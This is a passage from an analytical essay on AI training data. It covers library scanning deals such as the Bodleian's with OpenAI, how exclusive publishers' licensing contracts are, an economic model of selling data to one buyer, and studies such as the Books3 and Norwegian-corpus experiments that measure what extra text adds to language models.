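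The preamble to the directive states that a private partner may need some years of exclusivity to recoup its investment, but that the period should be as short as possible. Google has not published what it spent on the European scans or what it earned from them, so no one outside the company knows whether 15 years was reasonable or far too long.

Public money also paid for book scanning. The French national library's Gallica programme and several German projects digitised books without Google, and Open Future estimates that all such European scans total between one and two million volumes. That is well under half the number Google paid to scan.

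The bargain has become worse for libraries for a reason neither side could have foreseen. In 2010, almost nobody was asking for an entire library's text for commercial purposes, so libraries lost little by giving up that use. Now it is the use AI companies want most. A library negotiating today knows this and has more than one possible partner.

### The Bodleian's agreement with OpenAI

Oxford's Bodleian Libraries, one of Google's early partners, made a deal with OpenAI in 2025. Part of the $50 million that OpenAI was giving to a group of research institutions went to digitisation at Oxford (Fortune, 2025). Bodleian Libraries' *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education*, dated 4 March 2025, described a five-year partnership that included a pilot project to scan public-domain material. The first collections would include 3,500 dissertations from 1498 to 1884,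 which students and researchers everywhere would be able to search.

The pilot produced about 125,000 images of dissertations and 429,000 files of handwritten catalogue cards, according to Bodleian Libraries' *Bodleian Digitisation Research project*. Staff also scanned thousands of books at the library's storage site in Swindon. These numbers are small for a library with some 14 million printed items.

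In September 2026 the Guardian reported on internal documents showing that OpenAI had put the scans into its training data. One document described the material as "used to populate the OpenAI training set", according to The News International's *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026). The 2025 announcement had not explicitly mentioned this. Some staff, including members of the library's governance committee, worried about damage to the library's reputation.

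Oxford denied hiding the purpose of the deal. Its spokesperson called the material "modest in scale" and said it was out of copyright, OpenAI's use was not exclusive, and the library would start publishing the scans openly within months. OpenAI's spokesperson said that training on such texts helps models reflect different cultures and periods of history.

If Oxford publishes the scans as promised, this deal is much better for OpenAI's competitors than the Google contracts were. They will wait perhaps two years instead of 15 and need nobody's permission. OpenAI still gets the text first, but 125,000 pages of old dissertations are unlikely to put it far ahead. Secrecy is the stronger complaint, because scholars and staff could not object to a use they had not heard of, and other libraries could not learn what OpenAI was willing to pay for.

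Days after the report, Bodleian Libraries (2026) issued an AI policy, dated 29 September, that promises "clear information" about how the libraries let others use their collections. The policy followed a long consultation, so the timing may be a coincidence.

### What American libraries agreed in April 2026

Leo Lo, who became head of the University of Virginia Library in 2025, found that AI companies were approaching research libraries one at a time with requests for letters, photographs, oral histories and manuscripts. Many of these exist in only one place. On 3 April 2026, his library and eleven others, including those of Duke, Northwestern and Rice, launched joint commitments on how to answer such requests. UVA Library's *Joining Forces* traces the idea to a meeting of staff from more than 42 institutions.

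UVA Library's *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026) mainly calls on libraries to make separate agreements for digitisation funding and AI training rights. A company could then no longer obtain training rights just by paying for digitisation. Signatories also ask each company exactly what it plans to do with the material. They prefer retrieval, in which an AI system looks up a document when it answers a question, because the library can keep control of the document and withdraw it later. Since a document cannot be withdrawn from the weights of a trained model, signatories start from a presumption against approving broad commercial training.

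The libraries also keep a confidential record of the kinds of requests they receive and the general terms they are offered, though not the prices. They try to avoid confidentiality agreements that would prevent this. Google's European partners had no such record and often could not compare contracts with one another.

The commitments are weak in other ways. They are voluntary, run for twelve months and lapse in April 2027 unless the signatories renew them. They apply only to special collections and to new requests, so they do not affect the Google contracts. No library has to refuse anything. The text expressly rules out an agreement to refuse to deal with a company, probably because competitors who jointly boycott a buyer can break antitrust law.

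The signatories mainly want to preserve the link between a document and what a model derives from it, which is also a different concern from the fear that a few companies will hold data that others lack. A library that turns down every developer protects that link and gives no company an advantage, but it also gives newcomers nothing to train on. European libraries interviewed by Open Future were divided. Some wanted to attach conditions to commercial use, while others would take part in a shared collection only if anyone could use public-domain books for any purpose. According to Fortune, when OpenAI approached the Boston Public Library, its staff told the company that whatever it helped to digitise would be for everyone.

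## How exclusive are the data that AI companies license, collect or commission?

The Boston Public Library could insist that its scans serve everyone because it does not depend on selling text. Publishers do, and an AI company might pay one of them extra to keep an archive from rivals. OpenAI has contracts with Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp, but all three also deal with its competitors. Reddit has licensed its posts to Google, the Associated Press supplies Google with news, and News Corp signed with Meta in March 2026. Some critics nevertheless write as though exclusive deals were already normal. Kristelia García, a legal scholar, describes OpenAI's contracts with all three as exclusive.

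### What the contracts say

Most contracts are confidential, so outsiders depend on leaks, company accounts and press releases. The prices below come mainly from Quartz and Press Gazette, a British trade publication that keeps a running list of deals with news publishers. Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive, gives several of the contract lengths in Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*.

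| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Length | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press to OpenAI, 2023 | Undisclosed | 2 years | No |
| Axel Springer to OpenAI, 2023 | About $13 million a year | 3 years | No, apart from one clause |
| Reddit to Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year | 2.5 years | No |
| Informa to Microsoft, 2024 | Over $10 million, then three annual payments | To 2027 | No |
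| News Corp to OpenAI, 2024 | Over $250 million in all, partly in credits | 5 years | Unknown |
| Financial Times to OpenAI, 2024 | $5–10 million a year | Unknown | Unknown |
| Wiley to an unnamed company, fiscal 2024 | $23 million | One-off | Unknown |
| New York Times to Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Unknown | Unknown |
| News Corp to Meta, 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | At least 3 years | Unknown |

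Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million from AI deals in one year. Wiley, another academic publisher, followed its first deal with one worth $21 million.

An unusual clause in Axel Springer's contract makes the company OpenAI's exclusive supplier of German-language news, according to *OpenAI Licenses News Archives*. The clause restricts who OpenAI can buy from, so other German publishers have apparently lost it as a customer. Axel Springer can still sell to others and has since expanded a partnership with Microsoft, so the clause doesn't keep any data from OpenAI's competitors.

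Nobody has published a proper count of exclusive deals. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) list 73 deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, though four are lawsuits. They found no public price for 57 of the 73, and their table has no column for exclusivity. Their total for disclosed payments, $677.3 million, is hard to use because it adds one year of Reddit's contract with Google to all five years of News Corp's with OpenAI. Press Gazette's list of about 40 entries describes Informa's deal as non-exclusive but rarely mentions exclusivity for the others. Kelly says non-exclusive terms are the norm and names six sellers that have them.

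The deals publishers have made are better evidence of exclusivity than their press releases. At least ten publishers on Press Gazette's list have made deals with more than one AI company, among them the Financial Times, Le Monde, Hearst and Condé Nast. According to Everything-PR, the Associated Press added Anthropic as a customer in November 2026. But the buyers do not always get the same rights. Le Monde let OpenAI train on its articles but sold Perplexity, an AI search company, only the right to use them in answers. A publisher could therefore appear on the list several times and still have granted training rights to just one company.

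Public lists also leave out many deals. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) reports a former Meta dealmaker's estimate that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. If that is right, only 1 or 2 percent of deals are public. A company that had paid for exclusive access might well prefer not to disclose it.

### From training to looking things up

Many newer deals pay for retrieval, so they may add little or nothing to a training corpus. Digiday noticed that OpenAI explicitly mentioned training when it announced its early deals, but promised summaries, quotes and links when it announced its deal with the Washington Post in April 2025.

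Kelly counted two deals with live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026. He counted 12 deals of every kind in 2023 and projected 36 for 2026, so the share with such terms would rise from one in six to nearly all. Training has become less common. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and by September 2026 it was the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent of the 99 deals Kelly had logged. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the real fall may be smaller than these figures suggest.

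The difference between training and retrieval licences matters for the fear that AI companies are accumulating knowledge, because a developer keeps what its model has learned after a training licence ends. When a retrieval licence ends, the developer loses access to the articles, though it may keep its records of what people asked.

### When it pays to sell to one buyer

An example with invented numbers shows why a seller might choose exclusivity. Two AI companies each earn $50 million a year, and a publisher has an archive that would improve their products. If only one company gets the archive, it takes customers from the other and earns $70 million, while its rival's earnings fall to $40 million. If both get it, neither has an advantage and each earns $52 million.

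If a company expects its rival to get the archive otherwise, it would pay up to $30 million for exclusive rights, because it would earn $70 million with them and $40 million if its rival had them. Each company would pay up to $12 million for an ordinary licence, because it would earn $52 million if both had the archive and $40 million if only its rival did. Two ordinary licences would bring the publisher at most $24 million, so it can earn more by selling exclusive rights to one company.

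Now suppose the archive mainly attracts new customers instead of moving existing ones between companies. A company that has it alone earns $60 million and its rival $48 million, but if both have it, each earns $58 million. Exclusive rights are now worth at most $12 million, while two non-exclusive licences bring in up to $20 million.

Write W for the profit of a company that has the data alone, L for the profit of its rival without the data, and B for the profit of each when both have it. Selling to one pays better when

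W − L > 2(B − L), which is the same as W + L > 2B

The seller gains from exclusivity when the two companies would together earn more if only one of them had the data. That tends to happen when selling the data to both would mostly make them compete harder on price. Real buyers bargain, so a publisher would get less than these maximum prices, but the comparison still shows whether it would benefit from exclusivity.

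Most text archives probably resemble the second case. A newspaper's back issues may make a chatbot a little better, but they are unlikely to make many people switch chatbots. Buyers also pay for protection from lawsuits, which is worth just as much to a company when its rivals have it too. A publisher therefore has good reason to sell that protection to as many companies as it can.

The calculation changes if the owner of the data is an AI company. In the first example, an owner that keeps the archive to itself earns $70 million. If it sells its rival a licence, it earns $52 million plus at most $12 million for the licence, for a total of no more than $64 million. It therefore refuses to sell, which is the hoarding that Jones and Tonetti warned about.

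### Can a small company afford a licence?

A licence that anyone may buy still excludes those who can't afford it. The economist Christian Peukert points out that large content agreements carry fixed costs, because negotiating, auditing and integrating them takes specialised staff. Start-ups lack the huge number of users over which a large company can spread these costs. Peukert adds that early access or volume discounts can favour a large buyer as much as an exclusivity clause would. García notes that large developers can also pay partly in kind, by giving publishers privileged access to their newest tools. News Corp's deal with OpenAI includes payment of this kind, in the form of credits.

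The price of licensing data separates large developers from small ones much more than it separates the leaders from each other. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year. Twenty contracts at those prices, plus one the size of News Corp's, would cost $70 million to $150 million a year. A company that already spends hundreds of millions on building a model could afford that, but a university or a young start-up could not. Peukert's argument is theoretical, and he names no developer that tried to license an archive and failed.

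Contracts that charge by use are easier for small companies to afford, because a company with few users owes little. In October 2026 six publishers, including Sage and the BMJ group, agreed to share more than 20 million research papers with Redpine, a Swedish start-up that pays publishers and authors per use (Times Higher Education, *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up*, 2026). ProRata, an AI search start-up, has signed up more than 500 publications by offering them half its revenue, although Kelly said that as far as he knew it had not yet paid them. Both arrangements mainly cover using the text to answer questions, whereas publishers such as Wiley have taken a lump sum for the use of their text in training.

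Scanning also limits what book publishers can charge AI developers for training rights. Jia and colleagues list a deal in which HarperCollins licensed books for $2,500 each. A used copy may cost $15, and under the *Bartz* ruling a developer that buys one may scan it and train on it. The publisher can offer a clean file and freedom from legal risk, but for most titles the text is available elsewhere.

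Some text isn't licensed to any AI company because nobody has negotiated for it. The Scholarly Kitchen (2024) reported that licensing deals had so far been unavailable to small and medium-sized academic publishers. Local newspapers and many non-English publishers are also effectively absent from the market, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026). Their absence is unfair to them and leaves gaps in what models learn, but it doesn't give any AI company a licensed archive that its rivals lack.

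### What the buyers are paying for

Matthew Sag, another legal scholar, doubts that developers sign these deals mainly to get copyright permission for a unique corpus. Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts, so it could not sue a developer for infringing it. Google and OpenAI were more likely paying for a reliable feed, since scraping programs break when a website changes, and for protection against claims that scraping breaches the site's terms. Reddit had more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments by the end of 2023. It told investors that this material was already a foundational part of how many leading models had been trained, so developers evidently had much of it before they paid.

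The Associated Press archive text that OpenAI licensed is also freely available on the open web. One professor told the news agency that the deal could still be useful to OpenAI, because the company would keep a stock of trusted text even if it lost lawsuits and had to delete other training data.

Sag also points out that any one publisher produces little text compared with what training uses. At its present rate, the New York Times would take about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. This is a good argument that licences could not replace the open web. It is weaker evidence about whether a particular archive is worth having, because developers do not value all tokens equally. Anthropic's staff, for instance, ranked books well above web pages.

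Reddit's posts may become harder to get without paying. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Reddit asked them to stop. In late 2026 it planned to test making the site readable only to logged-in users, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it (Vargas, 2026, *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*). If Reddit requires logins everywhere, companies that have already copied the site will still have the old posts, but newcomers will have to buy them or find someone else's copy.

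Reddit, though, shows no sign of wanting to license its data to only one customer. Its 2024 prospectus described data licences worth at least $203 million over two to three years, according to 404 Media. At the end of 2025, Reddit still expected $143.7 million from long contracts, mostly for content. Its chief executive told investors in July 2026 that the market extends beyond Google and OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), the shares fell 21 percent the next day, after the company failed to announce a new deal. This suggests that investors also want more buyers.

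### Data that competitors cannot buy

Google, Meta and X train models on their users' data, and each has reason to refuse to sell that data, like the owner in the example.

In 2023, X sold access to its posts for about $2.5 million a year, according to Jia and colleagues. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has since acquired X. The site shared users' data with xAI to train the chatbot Grok, but limited outsiders' access to its posts and restricted the use of those posts for AI training.

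Radsch reports that Meta has trained on public text and video from Facebook and Instagram. One database it used covers over 100 languages and holds billions of images and posts from Facebook. Microsoft has used material from LinkedIn, its search engine Bing and GitHub, one of the world's largest collections of computer code. These companies rely on terms of service that let them train on what users post. Many platforms changed their terms without explicitly notifying users, and where people can opt out, they are usually included by default. Meta gave Europeans an opt-out only after a backlash and legal complaints.

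Google's holdings are probably the largest. Its search engine has about two billion users, and 15 Google products each have more than 500 million. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. If all of it contained continuous speech at 150 words a minute, a year of uploads would hold around three trillion tokens, a fifth of the Llama 3 corpus. The true figure must be much lower, because many videos consist of music, silence or copies of other videos. But few other companies receive nearly as much new speech, along with pictures of what the speakers are talking about.

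Outsiders can see much of this material, including YouTube's videos, public posts on X and public code on GitHub. Technical limits and the sites' terms make it hard, but not impossible, to copy in bulk. Outsiders can't see how people behaved, such as what they searched for, which result they chose and when they stopped watching a video.

Google's search engine may also help it get other people's text on better terms. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, says in a lawsuit that it can't keep its articles out of Google's AI summaries and still appear normally in search results. Google calls the claims meritless. If Penske is right, blocking Google's crawler would hurt a publisher much more than blocking an AI start-up's, so Google can get articles without negotiating a licence that its competitors would need.

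### Chats and answers written to order

Chat logs are as private as search records and often contain more detail. When a user tells a chatbot that its code failed, pastes in the error message and accepts a corrected version, the log records both a problem and its solution. Competitors can't scrape these conversations, and privacy law and customers' expectations make it hard for the developer to sell them. Outsiders know little about how many such conversations each developer keeps or uses for training.

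There is clearly demand for records of what people ask. Kelly reports that AI companies pay Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, partly for the questions. Some publishers in turn ask AI companies for logs that show when a user's question led to one of their articles. But several companies run popular chatbots, so no single company has all the conversations, and a newcomer can start to collect its own as soon as people use its product. (Whether the leaders' larger numbers of users let them pull further ahead is a separate question.)

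AI companies also commission new data. A developer might pay a chemist to write a difficult problem, a full solution and a marking scheme, then use them in post-training to teach or grade a model. The contract can bar the chemist from giving the work to anyone else, and the developer does not have to publish it. Meta's $14 billion investment in Scale AI, a company that organises such work, suggests how much developers care about having a supply. However, that money bought a share of the business, so it does not measure what Meta spends on data.

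Commissioned data can be more exclusive under contract than anything a newspaper sells, but a competitor can hire another chemist to write similar problems, or even the same one once the contract allows it. If 50,000 problems cost $200 each, the set costs $10 million, and a second company can order one of similar quality for about the same price. The second company may not know which problems are worth ordering, because the first learned that by testing its own models and kept the results secret, but it can find out with enough money and some trial and error.

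### The data that money cannot replace

Search records are the most walled off of these data. A well-funded rival can license Reddit's posts, pay its own experts and collect chats from its own users, but it has no comparable way to obtain years of queries and clicks from two billion people. To collect them itself, it would need a search engine about as popular as Google's, and an American court has found that Google holds an illegal monopoly in that market.

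A search query mostly shows what somebody wanted to know, and the pages that answered it are often open to everyone. Google's extra information is about which of those pages people chose and which they left at once. That can help a developer pick better text to train on or find a better source for an answer, but it contains few facts about subjects such as chemistry or history that a rival could not read elsewhere.

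## How much does extra data add to what a model knows?

Books, newspapers and journals contain far more facts than search records do, but a model trained on most of the open web may have learned many of those facts already. The cleanest way to measure what a corpus adds is to train two models that differ only in whether they had it, then give both the same tests. Researchers have done this with small models, but it costs too much at the scale of the leading commercial models. Two economists therefore looked for an accident that could partly substitute for the experiment.

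### Books3 and the missing names

The accident was Books3, a collection of about 196,000 books that a programmer, Shawn Presser, took from a pirate library and put online for training language models. The library was much more active in some years than in others. Almost 14 percent of the collection dates from 2013 and 2014, and very little dates from after 2020. A book from 2013 was therefore far more likely to end up in Books3 than one from 2022, whatever its subject or quality.

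In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) used this pattern to estimate how Books3 affected six commercial models. They collected 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. From each book they took up to 100 short passages, blanked out the one name in each, and asked the models to fill it in. In one passage, from the children's novel *The Lightning Thief*, someone pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the missing name is "Grover". People who haven't memorised the book score about zero on questions like this.

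Jia and Nagaraj predicted each book's chance of being in Books3 from its publication year alone, then tested whether the models did better on books with a higher predicted chance. Comparing books inside and outside Books3 directly would mislead, because pirates may prefer popular books, which the models would do better on anyway.

| Model | Average score | Gain from Books3, in percentage points |
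|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | None detectable |

Having the book helped GPT-3.5 Turbo get about three more names right in every hundred. The model got only 12 in a hundred right on average, so this is a relative gain of 23 percent. Sag's *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* calls the gains of 21 to 23 percent an artefact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. Sag is right that the definition is narrow, because recalling that a satyr is called Grover is very different from understanding a novel, and even more different from answering a medical question.

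The method is harder to judge because it could err in either direction. A book from 2022 has had less time to attract reviews and articles, so a model might have learned less about it even if Books3 had never existed. That would make the gain look too large, although the estimates barely changed when Jia and Nagaraj accounted for how many reviews and ratings each book had. The gain could also look too small. They got the full text of every book from LibGen, a pirate library that Meta also used to train its Llama models, so some of the books supposedly missing from Llama's corpus may have been in it.

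The gain was largest for books with few reviews on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. A model can learn the names of a famous novel's characters from summaries, quotations and fan sites without the novel itself, but an obscure book has no such substitutes. For books with more than 1,000 reviews, the estimated effect of Books3 was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj find puzzling. It is hard to see why having a book would make a model worse at naming its characters, so this result is a reason for caution about the other estimates. Another difference between publication years may be affecting the result for that group.

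Of the two Llama models, the one with 70 billion weights gained from Books3 but the one with 8 billion did not. If larger models generally retain more from obscure texts, the training experiments below, which all used small models, will understate what a private library is worth to a leading company.

### Norway's books and newspapers

In late 2023 Norwegian publishers complained to their government that AI developers might use their books without paying. The culture ministry asked the National Library of Norway to find out how much training on the books improved a model. The library was well placed to do so because it had already digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 percent of the country's newspapers.

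de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, describe the experiment. The base corpus had 40 billion words from websites, Wikipedia, computer code, government reports and old books. The extended corpus had 82 billion. It added 26 billion words of copyrighted books and newspapers, together with more foreign text to keep the balance between languages the same. The researchers trained a model of 7 billion weights on each corpus and tested both on 28 tasks in Norwegian.

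The model with the extended corpus scored 6.73 percent higher. Both models were trained on about 256 billion tokens, which took roughly three passes through the smaller corpus and two through the extended one. The improvement therefore came from more varied or better text, not longer training.

To see which types of text helped, the researchers trained the base model a little further on one type at a time.

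| Material added | Billions of words | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.40% |

Some of each gain may come from the extra training, which the base model did not get, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the individual numbers. Adding newspapers alone helped nearly as much as adding newspapers and nonfiction books together. The books would have given a gain of about 3 percent to a developer with nothing else to add, but almost none to one that already had the newspapers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue more generally that a dataset's value depends on what the buyer already has.

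Fiction lowered the score, which is a bad sign for Anthropic, since most of the books it bought were novels. But the Norwegian tests didn't cover storytelling or creative writing, where novels would be most likely to help. The model trained on fiction did produce more varied language. De la Rosa and colleagues ask for better tests before anyone concludes that novels are useless.

The 6.73 percent also mostly reflects skills other than knowledge. The researchers grouped the tasks into nine skills, such as translation, grammar, summarising and judging whether a review is favourable, and only one of the nine was knowledge of the world. A model can do better on most of the others by handling Norwegian better, without learning any new facts about Norway.

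In another version of the experiment, the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, and continued training it on each of the two corpora. The advantage of the copyrighted texts nearly disappeared, and the version without them ranked slightly ahead on world knowledge.

De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that either Mistral 7B had already been trained on so much text that more added little, or its undisclosed corpus already contained similar books and newspapers. If the first explanation is correct, companies without a private library could make up for it with plenty of ordinary text. If the second is correct, both versions of the model were trained on this kind of material, so we can learn little from the experiment about doing without it. Only Mistral could settle the question, by publishing what it trained on.

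### Taking the news away

The web has far more text in English than in Norwegian, so a developer can lose much of the English text before a model gets worse. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* using FineWeb-Edu, a large public collection of educational web pages. They removed every page from sites that had barred AI companies' crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8 percent of the tokens, mostly from publishers of news, science and health information. They then trained models of 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with and without those pages.

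On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained with the pages averaged 42.5 percent and the one trained without them averaged 42.8. Fan and colleagues then removed 1,158 news publishers entirely, another 4 percent of the tokens, and the average was 42.6. These differences are too small to mean anything. Even on questions about politics and recent changes in the world, where newspapers should matter most, the model trained without newspapers did no worse.

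A good part of the explanation is that other sites copy news articles. Fan and colleagues searched the corpus for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times article. Removing the sites that had opted out reduced the share of such documents by only about a quarter, from 0.354 percent to 0.267 percent. Many of the remaining documents were copies that other sites had published. A newspaper that blocks crawlers from its own pages has much less control over those who quote or reprint it.

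The model trained without the blocked sites was, however, worse with facts from tables and lists, and more likely to accept statements altered to be false. It also scored 27.5 percent instead of 28.9 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from New York Times articles, but this result is weak because chance alone could change a score on that many questions by about that much. Model size mattered more. Among the Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, the version with half a billion weights scored 24.4 percent on the same questions and the one with 7 billion scored 36.4.

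Medicine was the exception. Fan and colleagues took a model that had trained for longer, on 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked sites, and trained it on a final 100 billion tokens that included some of those sites. Adding the medical sites raised its score on PubMedQA, a test of questions from biomedical research papers, from 61.4 to 63.0 percent. Its score on a set of health and science claims rose from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding the blocked mathematics and science sites made no clear difference to its score on a test of school and college science, perhaps because so many other pages explain the same material.

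The medical pages had not raised the PubMedQA score of a model with much less training. That may be noise, but another plausible explanation is that a model that has seen relatively little text still has a lot to learn from ordinary pages, and specialised ones become useful only after it has learned the basics. If so, a leading company would gain more from specialised archives than a newcomer would, but less from another billion words of general text.

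Newspapers helped the Norwegian models much more than the English ones, partly because they were a larger share of the data. The Norwegian newspapers came to 9 billion words, compared with a base corpus of 40 billion words, not all of them Norwegian. The English news sites made up only 4 percent of their corpus, and plenty of other English text could replace them. Scores on the Norwegian tests also depended on good Norwegian, which is more common in edited newspapers than on much of the web.

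A newer experiment points to a narrow benefit from books. *Stacked from One* (2026), a paper about helping models handle longer texts, compares models given further training with and without Books3. It measures perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among six equally likely tokens. Perplexity was higher without Books3. The paper attributes this to professional writers producing well-organised text with few errors. However, one of the test collections consists of old books, which a model trained on books should predict better anyway, and a model can predict prose more accurately without knowing more.

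### One book and a whole library

Lawyers argued over the value of books as training data in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their works. According to Futurism's *Book Worms*, an expert witness for Meta calculated that a single book changed a model's performance on standard tests by less than 0.06 percent, "a meaningless change no different from noise". Meta used this to argue that none of the authors' books had economic value as training data.

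Meta's own staff, by contrast, had considered books valuable. *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) quotes one employee who wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books" and another who thought it "really important for us to get books data ASAP". Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. The company gave up on licensing after finding that LibGen already had most of the books certain publishers could offer.

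The court also explains that the engineers badly wanted books because, as another of Meta's experts put it, books are "long but consistent". A book keeps to one style and structure for hundreds of pages, which helps a model learn to keep track of a long document or conversation. Most web pages are too short to teach that. According to the court, both sides agreed that models work better when they train on more high-quality material.

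Meta had an interest in a low number for each book, but the low number is probably correct, and it is consistent with the $100 million. If a library of 50,000 books let a model answer 500 more questions on a test of 10,000, its score would rise by five percentage points, which any developer would want. The average book would contribute one hundredth of a question. If the model gets about 70 percent of the questions right, chance can easily change its score by 40 or 50 questions, so no test of this kind could detect the effect of one book.

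Books also overlap. If ten books explain how to treat a burn, removing any one of them takes nothing away from what the model knows, because the other nine remain. Removing all ten could leave the model without that knowledge, even though testing the books one at a time would make each look worthless. The value of a library can therefore be much greater than the sum of what each book adds when the rest are already there.

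So the 0.06 percent figure may be a good argument against paying a large fee for one novel, but it is no evidence that a rival can do without a library of millions of books.

### The scaling formula

Each additional library still adds less than the one before it. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

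L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, which measures how badly the model predicts text and falls during training. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the error from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the error from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at about 0.28.

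If a developer adds 1 percent more tokens, the data part of the error falls by about 0.3 percent, because 1.01^−0.28 ≈ 0.997. Doubling the corpus cuts this part of the error by 18 percent. Halving the error from this part takes nearly twelve times as much text, because 2^(1/0.28) ≈ 11.9. Other estimates of β differ, but a small addition of data still has a small effect. With a β of 0.37, 1 percent more tokens would cut the data part by slightly less than 0.4 percent.

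How much a set of books helps a model depends on the size of the corpus they join. The copyrighted books in the Norwegian experiment come to 18 billion words, or roughly 24 billion tokens at the English ratio of tokens to words. Adding them to Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would enlarge the corpus by 0.16 percent and cut the data part of the error by about 0.05 percent. The Norwegian base corpus has only 40 billion words, so the same books would enlarge it by 45 percent and cut the data part of the error by about 10 percent, some 200 times as much.

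These figures are rough because Hoffmann and colleagues never trained on anything near 15 trillion tokens, and their formula treats every token as equally useful, whether it comes from spam or a surgical textbook. Anthropic's preference for books over web pages does not fit that assumption, and neither do the Norwegian results, since fiction and newspapers had opposite effects. The formula is a fair guide to the effect of adding more of the same sort of text, but a much worse guide to the effect of adding text about something else.

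### Why an average hides rare facts

The formula is also limited because L is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy-to-predict words that have little to do with knowledge. This limitation matters more than the previous one for the fear of locked-up knowledge.

A fact might determine only one token in a million, such as the name of the engineer who designed a certain Dutch pumping station. Training on the right book might raise the probability the model gives the correct name from 0.1 percent to 90 percent, which reduces the loss on that token from 6.9 to 0.1. For anyone who asks who designed the station, the model has gone from useless to reliable. But the average loss has fallen by only 6.8 divided by a million, or 0.0000068, which a developer watching the average would not notice.

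General tests have the same weakness. People write them about subjects that many people know, which are the subjects that many documents cover. If a corpus contains a share c of all documents in existence, and k documents scattered at random mention a certain fact, the chance that the corpus misses the fact entirely is

(1 − c)^k

Suppose the open web gives everyone 80 percent of all documents and only one company has the other 20 percent. A fact that appears in ten documents has about a one in ten million chance of being missing from the open web. For a fact that appears in only one document, the chance is one in five. The private documents therefore add a lot of rare knowledge but almost no common knowledge.

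Real documents are not scattered at random, which can help or hurt rivals. Newspapers copy one another, so a fact first published behind a wall soon appears outside it. But in a specialised field, all twenty journal articles that report a result may sit in the archives of two publishers, which gives rivals little more chance of finding the result than two articles would.

Jia and Nagaraj's results for obscure books fit this account, as does the finding that the blocked medical sites helped while the blocked news sites did not. But this evidence is indirect. Filling in characters' names is an odd test of rare knowledge, and a model won't necessarily learn a fact from a single document. The smaller Llama model seems to have learned almost nothing from Books3 about the books in that dataset.

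### What it would cost to write the corpus again

A corpus can also be valued by the labor needed to write it. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, looked at 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 and estimated what developers would have to pay people to write the same amount of text from scratch. To keep the estimate low, they assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a word costs about a fifth of a cent, and a 70,000-word novel costs $150.

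Even so, for most of the models, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Several recent corpora would each have cost more than $10 billion. At the same rate, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would cost about $24 billion. For three of the ten developers Kandpal and Raffel studied, the text would have cost more than a year's revenue.

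The true cost of the writing must be far higher. The estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* is $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing, almost 400 times as much. Kandpal and Raffel therefore make a strong case for their main point, that AI companies depend on an enormous amount of work that they mostly did not pay for.

Their estimate is much less useful as a measure of what the text adds to a model. It assigns the same cost to a million words of spam as to a million words of medical research. The ratios also depend heavily on the cost of training. DeepSeek-V3 has a higher ratio than GPT-4 largely because its developer spent so little on computing, which does not make its text more valuable. Nor can the total cost of a corpus be used to work out what its last tenth contributes, which may be very little even if the model could not do without the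 corpus as a whole.

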